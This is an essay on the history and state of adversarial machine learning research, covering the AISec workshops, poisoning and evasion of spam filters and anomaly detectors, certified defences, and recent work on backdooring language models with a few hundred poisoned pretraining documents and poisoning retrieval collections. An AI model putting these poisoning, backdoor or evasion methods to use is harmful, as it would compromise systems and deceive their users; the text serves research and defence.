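| Alexandria, 27 October 2008 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Chicago, 9 November 2009 | 24 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Chicago, 8 October 2010 | 15 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Chicago, 21 October 2011 | 18 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Raleigh, 19 October 2012 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The share of papers on attacks against learning did not grow under any reasonable classification, although some papers could fit more than one category.

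Laskov and Kloft wrote the only such paper in 2009, which proposed a framework for measuring the security of learning methods. Privacy on social networks and intrusion detection took up much of the day, according to dblp's *2nd AISec@CCS 2009* (2009). George Danezis wrote about inferring people's privacy settings, and Staddon about finding "hidden" connections on LinkedIn.

Markus Jakobsson argued that the CAPTCHA might be near the end of its useful life and proposed another way to limit automated access to websites. A CAPTCHA works only as long as people are better than programs at some task, so progress in machine learning weakens it. Websites kept using CAPTCHAs for many years, but he was right about where they were heading. AI is now making them obsolete, according to *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* in Communications of the ACM, and researchers are rethinking tests that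 ask people to click on images to prove they are human.

Greenstadt edited the 2010 proceedings. That year had the fewest submissions, and AISec accepted two-thirds of them. The programme listed in dblp's *3rd AISec 2010* (2010) ranges from wireless sensors that detect physical intruders to the detection of phishing addresses. The paper closest to attacks on learning is about writers who disguise their style. But the keynote speaker was Doug Tygar of the Berkeley group, and his talk led to an invited paper at the next workshop, *Adversarial machine learning*, by Ling Huang, Tygar and three colleagues.

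The 2011 workshop was the high point for the subject. Besides the invited paper, dblp's *4th AISec@CCS 2011* (2011) lists a position paper by Blaine Nelson, Battista Biggio and Laskov on the risks of learning in adversarial environments, and a poster by Anshuman Singh and colleagues on deployable models of adversarial classification. The keynote speaker, Dawn Song of Berkeley, had used machine learning both to expose weaknesses in real systems and to build defences. Meltem Sönmez Turan's talk on the same day was unrelated to adversarial learning. It presented a way to construct de Bruijn sequences, which are useful in cryptography and contain every possible string of a given length exactly once.

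For 2012 the organisers listed "Adversarial Learning" first among their topics and also asked for papers on open problems (ACM, 2012). But none of the ten papers in dblp's *5th AISec@CCS 2012* (2012) was mainly about attacks on learning. Several dealt with opponents who change. Singh and colleagues, for instance, tracked how malware families drift over time. Jung-Wei Chou, Shou-De Lin and Chen-Mou Cheng tested machine learning as a tool for attacking ciphers.

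The host conference may have given authors a different idea of what the workshop was for. The workshop description in SIGSAC's *Post-Conference Workshops (October 19, 2012)* (2012) refers to solutions "that leverage AI technologies", such as detecting spam, phishing and insider threats. But a likelier reason is that few people worked on attacks against learning, and those who did could also publish elsewhere. The survey *SoK* covered about 120 papers on learning in security from 2008 to early 2016, nearly all from leading conferences. In about three-quarters of them, the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. Only two included an attacker who also tried to poison or mislead the detector. By comparison, AISec's roughly one paper a year on attacks against learning was a fairly high number.

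### How to update a detector

*Keep your friends close*, a 2009 AISec paper by Angelos Stavrou, Gabriela Cretu-Ciocarlie, Michael Locasto and Salvatore Stolfo, addressed how to retrain a detector on new traffic without letting an attacker poison it. Three of the four had also worked on the shellcode paper in the special issue.

The four researchers started from the fact that both users and systems change for legitimate reasons. If a company adds a photo gallery to its website, requests for the new pages look unlike anything in the training data, so the detector raises false alarms. If the company removes an old login page, the detector still classifies requests for that page as normal, and an attacker who looks for it may go unnoticed. This drift was well known, but the researchers found little work on how to keep a running detector up to date. They were interested in legitimate changes such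 as those to a server's files or database. A detector that gets information about the new gallery from the server does not have to infer from the traffic that the requests are harmless. An attacker who can only send traffic cannot fake that information, though one who has already broken into the server can.

The paper described the difficulties but did not resolve them. In 2016, *SoK* found that many applications of learning in security still assumed stationarity, so designers seem largely not to have addressed the problem.

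Nico Görnitz, Marius Kloft, Konrad Rieck and Ulf Brefeld brought in a human expert. In *Active learning for network intrusion detection*, also from 2009, they began with a detector that encloses normal traffic in a ball. Unlike the Berkeley detector of 2006, it fits both the centre c and the radius R of its ball to the data. It represents each piece of traffic as a point xᵢ, and makes the following sum as small as possible:

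R² + C Σ ξᵢ, where ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Minimising the first term keeps the ball small. The second term penalises leaving points out, since each ξᵢ is zero if its point lies inside the ball and grows with the point's distance outside. The constant C sets the balance between the two terms. A small C gives a tight ball and more false alarms. Increasing C enlarges the ball until it contains nearly all the training points, including any attacks among them.

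This formula uses no labels. An expert could label some requests but has no time to inspect millions. The researchers therefore had the program select the requests it was least confident about for the expert to label. Labels for points near the ball's surface help to show where the surface should run, because those points could fall on either side. Labelling a point deep inside would change little, since it is probably normal. In tests on network traffic, their method needed little labelling and consistently did better than existing methods in the situations that mattered.

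The method could also give limited protection against poisoning. An attacker who drags the Berkeley ball towards a target submits points at its edge, which are the points this program would refer to the expert. But a request only has to be unusual to move the ball, so an expert who checks such requests one at a time may correctly label each one harmless and so approve the whole attack. An attacker could also send so many doubtful requests that the expert has no time for the rest.

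### Can writers hide from a classifier?

*Empirical evaluation of authorship obfuscation using JGAAP* (2010), by Patrick Juola and Darren Vescovi, tested a different kind of evasion, in which writers disguise their style. Authorship attribution programs learn the habits of several people from samples of their writing, such as their choice of common words or use of punctuation, and then identify which of them wrote an anonymous text. Most studies had assumed that the writers were not trying to hide.

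Juola and Vescovi used the program JGAAP to test many methods for identifying authors on essays collected by Michael Brennan and Greenstadt, whose writers had deliberately masked their style. Many of the more accurate methods still worked, which could help investigators but also expose people with good reason to stay anonymous.

It does not show that such classifiers can resist a determined opponent. The writers disguised themselves by instinct, without testing their essays against the classifier. They were like Lowd and Meek's spammer who adds random dictionary words without knowing which ones help. A writer who could submit drafts to the classifier and revise them until it named someone else would be a much stronger attacker.

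### What came of meeting every year

Because the workshop met every year, researchers could respond to one another's work. Barreno and his colleagues listed open problems in 2008, Laskov and Kloft proposed a way to measure security in 2009, and Tygar's 2010 keynote became a full paper in 2011. ACM also published the proceedings each year, so people who had not attended could still read the position papers. By comparison, few papers from the 2007 NIPS workshop are on record.

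Researchers who worked on attacks also helped to run the series. Nelson co-wrote the Berkeley paper in 2008, wrote a position paper of his own in 2011 and was one of the three programme chairs in 2012. Benjamin Rubinstein, another co-author of the 2008 paper, helped to edit the 2011 proceedings and was also a programme chair in 2012. The 2012 review committee included Tygar, Laskov and Fabio Roli. By then the chairs had added to the original mission. In *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2012)*, Cárdenas, Nelson and Rubinstein (2012) wrote that the workshop was also about the implications of using learning on adversarial problems, and that it should present security needs to the people who design learning algorithms.

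The organisers of SecArt, a similar series that met at artificial intelligence conferences from 2009, hoped eventually to merge it with AISec, according to Vumetric's *[SecArt-11] IJCAI Workshop on Intelligent Security* (2011). The existence of a second series suggests that AISec, which always met at a security conference, was not reaching everyone in artificial intelligence.

AISec's broad scope helped it survive. It had one paper a year on attacks against learning, so a workshop on that subject alone could hardly have met annually, but AISec could also fill its programme with botnets, phishing and privacy settings. This left people working on attacks with little time together. Most sessions were organised by application, such as malware or network security, so a paper on a weakness common to all learning systems didn't fit neatly into any of them and usually ended up among the position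 papers. The open problems that came out of AISec in these years came from individual groups of authors, and other speakers were under no pressure to test their own detectors against them.

The two communities also did not grow together as Balfanz and Staddon had hoped. *Proceedings of the 2016 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security Workshop* (2016) still describes security researchers as treating learning as a black box and learning researchers as seldom thinking about security. The summary of the *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)* (2017) is more positive about the minority who worked between the two fields, crediting them with creating secure learning as a new branch of research.

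## The 2008 paper on open problems in the security of learning

*Open problems in the security of learning* was the only paper about attacks on learning at the first AISec workshop. Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) wanted the eight-page paper to start a discussion, and they proposed three directions for research. According to the abstract, researchers should find bounds on an attacker's influence to understand what an attacker can and cannot do to a learning system. They should also investigate the value of the attacker's capabilities, since an attack's success depends largely on what the attacker knows and can change. Finally, they should develop techniques for secure learning.

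These directions are too broad for a single result to settle. Marco Barreno had been more specific that May in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008). He called for a general way to measure how much effort an attack takes. He asked whether hiding information about a classifier can protect it the way a secret key protects an encrypted message, and how to measure what a piece of information is worth to either side. He also asked whether a filter should learn from one user's mail or from everybody's. These questions come from a separate work by only one of the eight authors, but they make the three directions concrete enough to judge. The group returned to another of the thesis's concerns, private information inside a trained filter, in its 2011 paper.

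### What 101 messages did to SpamBayes

Both lists came out of the Berkeley group's experiments on SpamBayes, a spam filter they poisoned with training emails that contained whole dictionaries. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who wrote 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

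The way SpamBayes scores words explains why so few messages are enough. Apart from a small correction for rare words, the score is

s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A score near 1 points to spam. Take an inbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, in which a client's surname occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. Now an attacker sends 101 messages that contain the surname along with the rest of a dictionary, and the recipient marks them as spam. This makes s about 2%, while h is still 0.2%, and the score jumps to 0.91. A common word such as "Tuesday", which occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, only rises from 0.09 to 0.23. The attacker's 101 messages do not have to outweigh the other 10,000, only the few that contain the same rare word. SpamBayes also judges each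 message by at most 150 words, those with the most extreme scores, so the surname will probably be one of them.

The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack, because each message contained tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that in one test, the 204 attack messages contained over six times as many words as all the other training mail together. A filter that refused to learn from extremely long messages would have stopped this version of the attack, though an attacker could then have sent more, shorter messages.

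### How many points it takes to move a mean

The Berkeley group had reason to hope for bounds, because they already had one for their detector of 2006, the ball of radius R around the mean of its training points. Each hostile point at the edge of the ball drags the mean a little less far than the one before. If the detector starts with n points, then i hostile points move the mean by

R × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)]

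The sum in brackets is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i, which is ln(1 + i/n). To move the mean by a distance d, the attacker therefore needs ln(1 + i/n) to be at least d/R, so i must be at least n(e^(d/R) − 1).

The second column of the table gives the result for a detector that starts with 1,000 honest points.

| Shift of the mean, in radii | Hostile points needed if the detector keeps all data | Hostile points needed if it discards old data | Share of new data needed if honest data keep arriving |
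|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

The other columns come from later work by Kloft and Laskov. They objected that a detector that never discards old points cannot adjust to legitimate changes in traffic, which is the reason for retraining it. So they studied detectors that hold a fixed number of points and drop one whenever a new one arrives. Under the simplest rule, every hostile point moves the mean by R/n, so the steps no longer shrink and the attacker needs only n × d/R points. Dropping the oldest point or a random one is no safer. When the detector dropped the point closest to the new one, the mean still moved at a steady rate in simulations, even though an attacker who keeps submitting similar points should then mostly replace their own. With many features, it moved faster than under the simplest rule.

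At the AISec workshop of 2009, Laskov and Kloft had proposed a general procedure for this kind of analysis. The analyst describes the learner and the attacker formally, states the attacker's limits, works out the best attack within them, and then bounds what it can achieve. For the forgetful detector, the limit that matters is the share ν of new data that the attacker controls. Suppose the mean has already moved by D radii. A hostile point pushes it forward by R/n, and an honest point pulls it back by D × R/n on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the mean stops moving at

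D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.053 radii on average. This limit holds however long the attack lasts, so Kloft and Laskov rightly considered it a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one.

It assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points while the ball moves. If the ball moves far enough to leave many of them outside, those points no longer pull it back. The designer therefore has to watch the false positive rate and stop retraining when it gets too high. With a limit of 0.5% on false positives, the cap for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

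Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on web requests recorded at the Fraunhofer institute FIRST and on 20 kinds of real attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball. At such distances the exponential bound is almost worthless, because an attacker needs 197 points to shift the mean by 0.18 radii if the detector keeps all its data, and 180 if it discards old data. The attacker's share of the traffic mattered far more. By their formula, it must reach between 5.5% and 15%, depending on the attack. For one attack where the formula gave 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Producing 15% of the requests to a popular website would take a lot of resources, but it might be easy for a small company's site.

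### Bounds on poisoning in 2026

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples can, in the worst case, keep any learner's error rate from falling below β/(1 − β). If the attacker controls 1% of the examples, this limit is about 1%. SpamBayes's error rate under attack was far higher, which suggests that a better algorithm could have avoided most of the damage.

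Statisticians have since found such algorithms for estimating a mean. The median resists outliers well if there is a single feature, but small errors add up across many. If an attacker can shift the median of each of 10,000 features by a small amount, the overall estimate moves 100 times as far. Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), gave an efficient method whose error does not grow with the number of features. Hostile points that together shift the mean in some direction also spread the data unusually widely in that direction, so the method looks for such directions and removes the points responsible. The proof needs assumptions about the honest data, such as a normal distribution, that web traffic may not satisfy.

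Language models learn from text that anyone can put on the web, and recent results favour the attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, by adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, which wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

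The largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models safer. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text because they need fewer examples to learn. As with the client's surname in SpamBayes, another part of the explanation may be that if clean documents never contain the trigger, adding more of them does not counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Either way, a bound that allows 0.1% of the text to be poisoned, which would be generous for a spam filter, does not help if an attacker needs less than a hundredth of that.

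The finding may not extend to all kinds of poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when their pre-training data included gibberish or text that switches language. The damage depended on model size and on how far training had progressed.

Developers also train a model further before they release it, and the effect of this on attacks varies. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison consisted of posts in public discussions that favoured one name over another. When it made up 0.1% of the training text, the smallest model preferred the favoured name 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a clean model. After training to follow instructions, this model kept about 40% of the effect, while models 11 to 20 times larger kept less than 15%. Souly and colleagues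 saw one of their backdoors fade slowly when they continued training on clean text. But in one experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor that worked in 0.2% of cases after the first stage of training worked in 22.5% after the next stage and 20% at the end. A case counted if the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. This was a single run with one model, so the exact figures mean little, but a developer who tests a model only after the first stage could miss such a backdoor.

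Barreno's general measure of effort does not exist yet. Researchers use whichever unit suits the attack, such as hostile data points, shares of traffic, documents or queries, and sometimes money. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of such threats, it costs about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned pictures. The attack works because the collection lists the pictures' web addresses, and somebody who takes over an address can replace the picture there.

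The search for bounds has partly succeeded. Bounds exist for means and for several specific learning methods, and some are tight enough to predict whether a real attack will succeed. But nobody has a bound that would rule out a 250-document attack on a large language model trained on the open web.

### What is the attacker's knowledge worth?

Nelson and colleagues described what an attacker knows about a message the victim has yet to receive by assigning each word the probability that the message will contain it. An attacker who knows nothing gives every word the same probability and does best to send all of them, as in the dictionary attack. An attacker who knows the exact message needs to send only the words in it, as in the focused attack. In practice, the attacker will usually have to guess some of the words.

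They tested the focused attack with 300 attack messages against a filter trained on 5,000 others. An attacker with a 30% chance of guessing each word of the target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets from legitimate to spam or "unsure", SpamBayes's label for messages with mixed evidence. A better-informed attacker could remove the target from the inbox 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, but they show that an attacker can often succeed with partial knowledge of the target.

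A similar attack, which also needs very little material when the target is known, works on language models that look up documents before they answer. The attacker adds malicious documents to the collection the model searches and doesn't alter its training. In one attack mentioned in the 2026 review, five such documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

Barreno thought the value of information could be measured by how the success rate of the focused attack changes with the attacker's knowledge, or by the number of queries an attacker needs to find a way past a classifier. He hoped to combine such measures into one quantitative analysis, perhaps by including them in the attacker's costs, but no common unit has emerged. He also observed that attackers have information to protect, because they may need time before the attack takes effect and do not want to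 be traced. Backdoors suit such attackers well because the model behaves normally in any test without the trigger.

Most researchers now state the attacker's abilities in advance and work out what damage they allow. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe an attacker with four numbers: how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far the features of each can change, how far its label can change, and how much the attacker can alter the input that the classifier finally sees. They then look for all the combinations of these numbers under which the attacker cannot change a given prediction. The combinations show, for instance, how many more altered examples a prediction withstands if each alteration has to be small. This partly answers the second direction of the 2008 paper, because it measures the value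 of the attacker's abilities, at least for a single prediction. The value of the attacker's knowledge still has to be measured in separate experiments.

### Can a classifier have a secret key?

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a secure system should withstand an opponent who knows everything about it except the key. Barreno asked what the key of a classifier might be. A designer could hide the training data, the features or the type of rule that the classifier can learn. Barreno was almost certain that this would hinder an attacker somewhat, but he wanted to know if it could make the attacker's task prohibitively difficult, as a missing key does. Ronald Rivest had already pointed out in 1991 that learning an unknown rule from examples resembles breaking a code.

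An attacker may need only a nearly correct copy of a classifier, whereas a key has to be exactly right to be of any use. Such copies are often easy to make. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows the trained detector exactly, because anyone who can record traffic to the same application can train almost the same detector. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, from 2012, describes an attack designed for someone who has the victim's training data, but notes that a real attacker could use a substitute set from the same source.

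In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a copy of an image classifier run by the company MetaMind, using only the classifier's answers. They then altered pictures to fool the copy, and 84% of these pictures also fooled the original.

Secrecy helps more when the attacker has no similar data to learn from. The focused attack on SpamBayes worked less well when the attacker could guess fewer words of the target email, and a company can keep the text of a bid secret. But a filter for everyone's mail, or a language model trained on the web, learns mostly from text an attacker can also read.

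A real cryptographic key can protect something inside a classifier, but so far this mainly helps dishonest designers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that works only with a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a customer who tests the classifier without the key cannot find any input on which it differs from an honestly trained version.

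Barreno's question is partly answered. Many successful attacks have shown that hiding an ordinary classifier delays attackers without stopping them, but nobody has proved that a classifier with a protective key is impossible.

### Defences, then and now

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences in preliminary experiments in 2008. One was RONI, their test of each new message's effect on the filter. They drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the inbox, trained a filter with and without the new message, and repeated this five times. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught all the dictionary attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. But RONI failed to catch the focused attack.

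The other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so the filter might still tell them apart with higher thresholds. The researchers trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. It then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all the real spam "unsure", even when the attack made up just 1% of the inbox, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

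Defences with a provable guarantee came later. According to Rose and Oprea, the most popular approach is to train many classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote. Suppose a mail provider divides its training messages among 1,000 filters, using a fixed rule that depends only on the message itself. Each hostile message then reaches only one filter and can change at most one vote. If 620 filters classify a new message as legitimate and 380 as spam, an attacker has to change 120 votes to produce a tie, so 119 hostile messages cannot change the verdict, whatever they contain. The guarantee also covers focused attacks, which RONI could not detect.

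Training each filter on a separate part of the data, however, leaves each one with few examples. To withstand the 100 or so messages that ruined SpamBayes, even a unanimous vote needs at least 201 filters. With 10,000 training messages, each filter would learn from about 50, which is too few to make it very good. The filters can instead train on overlapping random samples, and some methods also add noise to the examples to obscure the attacker's changes. Until recently, each new combination of sampling and noise required its own proof. Rose and Oprea's method derives the guarantee from separate calculations for each component, and it covers several combinations that nobody had certified before.

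Guarantees for generated text are more recent. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certified that a language model's instructions to other programs remain valid when an attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the data. Another test certified over 90% of outputs against nine poisoned examples, for stretches of 20 or more tokens (words or parts of words). This is an advance on certifying a single label, though nine examples is still far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

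Voting changes how the classifier learns, and most designers would prefer a guarantee for the classifier they already have. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method that provides this guarantee for standard training. The method is exact, meaning that if it cannot certify a classifier, an attack within the stated limits exists. It represents the whole training process as one large optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size, so the method is unlikely to work for large models soon.

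The third direction is partly answered as well. In 2008 the group had a test that caught one of its own two attacks. Designers can now choose from a range of defences with proofs, but these tolerate few hostile examples or make the classifier less accurate, and the largest models are built without them. Eleven years after the position paper, four of its eight authors wrote about the work that remained in *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges*, the chapter on future directions in their textbook (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019).

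### One user's mail or everybody's

Barreno's question about local and global data came from an experiment on email viruses. A company can train one filter on the mail of all its employees or a separate filter for each. The shared filter has more data and can learn about a new virus from the first person who receives it. A personal filter models its owner's normal mail more accurately. Barreno suspected that personal data would help more against an attack on one user, and shared data more against attacks on everyone.

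Barreno compared a shared model, a personal model and a combination of the two on nine viruses, each time leaving one virus out of the training data and testing whether the program recognised it. The personal model at first classified nearly every message as a virus, but improved with more of the user's mail. The combined model missed only 2% or 3% of the messages from six of the viruses, but 81% of those from MyDoom.m, which kept changing both its subject line and its text. It also classified between 11% and 20% of normal messages as viruses, which he considered acceptable for new users.

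The combination did only slightly better than the shared model alone. Barreno thought that personal data might help after more than 50 messages per user, but his collection did not contain enough mail to find out. He also did not test an attack aimed at one user, where he expected personal data to matter most.

The same choice now arises in federated learning, where many phones or companies train one model without sharing their data, and any participant may be hostile. For some of these systems, researchers have proved guarantees about how many hostile participants the shared model can tolerate. It is still an open question whether personal data protect better against a targeted attack.

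## Ten questions about evading a classifier, 2010

The Berkeley group's next list of open problems, in *Classifier Evasion* (2010) by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, was much narrower and more mathematical. Its ten questions dealt only with evasion, and in particular with how many queries an attacker needs to get a message past a filter without spoiling the message.

They presented the paper in Barcelona on 24 September 2010, at the first meeting of PSDML, a workshop on privacy and security in machine learning and data mining held alongside the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD. Christos Dimitrakakis, Aris Gkoulalas-Divanis, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, Yücel Saygın and Vassilios Verykios organised the workshop. According to Gkoulalas-Divanis, Saygin and Verykios (2011), in *Foreword for the special issue of selected papers*, it had four subjects, two on privacy and two on security.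 The special issue took three papers on privacy, all about joint computation on data that several parties want to keep to themselves. The workshop's call for papers invited position papers of four to six pages on open problems, and listed Nelson, Rubinstein and Daniel Lowd among the reviewers. The proceedings, *Privacy and Security Issues in Data Mining and Machine Learning* (2011), contain 11 of the 21 submissions.

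### The problem that Lowd and Meek posed

Lowd and Meek had defined the problem in *Adversarial Learning* in 2005. An attacker has an ideal message, xᴬ, which the filter blocks, and knows one message that passes. The attacker knows which features the filter looks at and what type of rule it uses, but not the rule itself. Each query reveals only whether the filter blocks or passes one message.

A cost function A(x) measures how much less useful an input x is to the attacker than the ideal message. The usual choice, called the ℓ₁ cost, adds up the changes to the D features:

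A(x) = Σ c_d · |x_d − x_dᴬ|

Here c_d is the price of changing feature d by one unit. Removing the name of the product from an advertisement costs a spammer more than removing "hello". The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any input that passes:

MAC = inf { A(x) : the filter passes x }

The attacker rarely needs the input with the lowest cost. An input is near-optimal if it passes and its cost is at most (1 + ε) × MAC, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker accepts a cost up to 10% above the MAC.

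Nelson and colleagues call a family of classifiers searchable if a single algorithm can find a near-optimal input for every classifier in the family with a limited number of queries. That number must be polynomial in D, the number of features, and in L, the number of steps in a binary search of the required precision. A polynomial such as D² grows moderately as features are added, whereas 2ᴰ doubles with each new one. The definition counts queries and ignores computing time. A designer would prefer a family that is not searchable, because a proof that every attacker needs an enormous number of queries would be good evidence of security.

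Lowd and Meek showed that linear classifiers, which add up weights, offer no such protection. If the features are real numbers, the attacker can get past the filter with the least sacrifice by changing only the feature that lowers the score most relative to that sacrifice. To find it, the attacker first looks for two inputs that differ in one feature and get different answers, and uses them to reach a point very close to the boundary between the classes. From there the attacker changes each of the other features in turn and records how far it has to move before the answer flips, which is a shorter distance for features with larger weights.

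Words are harder because each one is either in a message or not, so the attacker cannot change it by a small amount. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Even so, they gave a method that finds a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, when all changes count equally. The attacker starts with a message that passes, undoes any unnecessary change, and tries to replace each pair of changes with a single different one, stopping when neither step helps. If a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would have a larger effect than two of the attacker's weakest changes combined, and the attacker would already have replaced those two with it.

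They tried this on two spam filters, 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the typical disguise for the naive Bayes filter took 23 changed words, about 14% more than the minimum, and 261,000 queries. The worst case took almost 6.5 million queries. An attacker who used only the 1,000 most common words typically needed 34 changes but only 25,000 queries. No disguise took more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. The experiment allowed changes only to the body of the email, and in 16% of runs the attacker found no word there that made a difference. These figures exclude those runs.

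Lowd and Meek ended by asking which classifiers are provably hard to evade, and what happens if the classifier is noisy, retrains often or uses features the attacker does not know. The 2010 list covers all of these questions.

### Seven queries along one line

Suppose an attacker can change only one feature, and knows that the lowest cost of passing lies somewhere between 1 and 1,024. Because the attacker cares about the ratio between costs, the best test point is the geometric mean of the two limits, √(1 × 1,024) = 32. If the filter blocks that input, the minimum lies between 32 and 1,024, and the next test is at √(32 × 1,024) ≈ 181. The number of steps is

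L = ⌈log₂( log₂(1,024 / 1) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

which is 7 for ε = 0.1. If the true minimum is 100, the attacker tries costs of 32, 181, 76, 117, 95, 105 and 99.8. The filter passes the input at 105 and blocks the one at 99.8, so the attacker can stop, having paid about 5% too much.

A message with D features can be changed in infinitely many directions. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), a companion paper, shows that an evader sometimes needs to try only 2D of them. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it blocks or the inputs it passes form a convex set. Examples include linear classifiers, for which both sets are convex, and detectors that accept everything inside a ball.

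Suppose the blocked set is convex and changing either of two features costs 1 per unit. An input with both features raised by 5 costs 10 and lies halfway between one with only the first raised by 10 and one with only the second raised by 10. If the filter blocks those two, it must also block the one between them. More generally, with D features, there are 2D inputs that reach a given cost by raising or lowering a single feature. If the filter blocks all of them, it blocks every input that costs no more. The attacker can therefore run the binary search along these 2D directions together, which takes at most 2D × L queries.

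The companion paper improves on this by searching a few steps along one direction before checking the others. This variant needs at most L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D queries. The paper also proves that no method can always succeed with fewer than D queries, or fewer than L. The table compares these figures for 1,000 features and costs between 1 and 1,024.

| Precision ε | Steps L | All directions together, at most | A few steps at a time, at most | Random order, average at most | Proven minimum in the worst case |
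|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 14,000 | 14,007 | 2,057 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 13 | 26,000 | 18,013 | 2,106 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 40,000 | 22,020 | 2,164 | 1,000 |

The improved method has no advantage at a precision of 10%, which is probably precise enough for a spammer. The column for random order comes from a simpler strategy, explained below.

If the passing set is convex instead, single-feature changes are not enough, because the lowest-cost passing input may change several features at once. The companion paper adapts a randomised method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala. To test a given cost, the attacker takes random walks through the passing set, collects about D points and computes their centre. A cut through the centre then removes a part of the set that cannot contain an input at or below that cost. Each cut is likely to remove at least a third of the volume, so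 after a number of cuts roughly proportional to D, the attacker has either found an input at that cost or can be fairly sure that none exists. Each point takes about D³ steps of the walk, which gives D⁵ queries in total. With 1,000 features that is 10¹⁵ queries, so the method is efficient only in the loose sense that the number of queries is polynomial in D.

The measure of cost matters too. Under the ℓ₂ cost, which is ordinary straight-line distance, Nelson and colleagues proved that evading a classifier with a convex blocked set can take at least

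α^((D − 2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the attacker must test about 10³⁷ points. An attacker who accepts twice the minimum distance still needs over a million. The points at a given distance form a sphere, and the flat surfaces between blocked points leave parts of the sphere outside them, so the attacker needs a huge number of points to be sure that nothing in those parts gets past the classifier.

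### Closing the gap between the bounds

The first questions in the position paper are whether the upper and lower bounds can be made to match and whether a deterministic polynomial strategy exists for all convex-inducing classifiers.

When the blocked set is convex, testing the directions in random order removes most of the gap. The attacker remembers the lowest-cost passing input so far, at cost C, and tests each direction once at C/(1 + ε). If the filter blocks the test input, that direction cannot lower C by a factor of 1 + ε, and the attacker drops it. If the input passes, the attacker runs a binary search along that direction and lowers C. In a random order, the k-th direction is the best one so far with a probability of at most 1/k, so the expected number of binary searches among 2,000 directions is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/2,000, or about 8.2. With seven steps each, the searches add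 at most about 57 queries on average to the 2,000 single tests, though an unlucky order takes more. For strategies that must do well every time, the bounds in the companion paper still differ by a factor of about √L.

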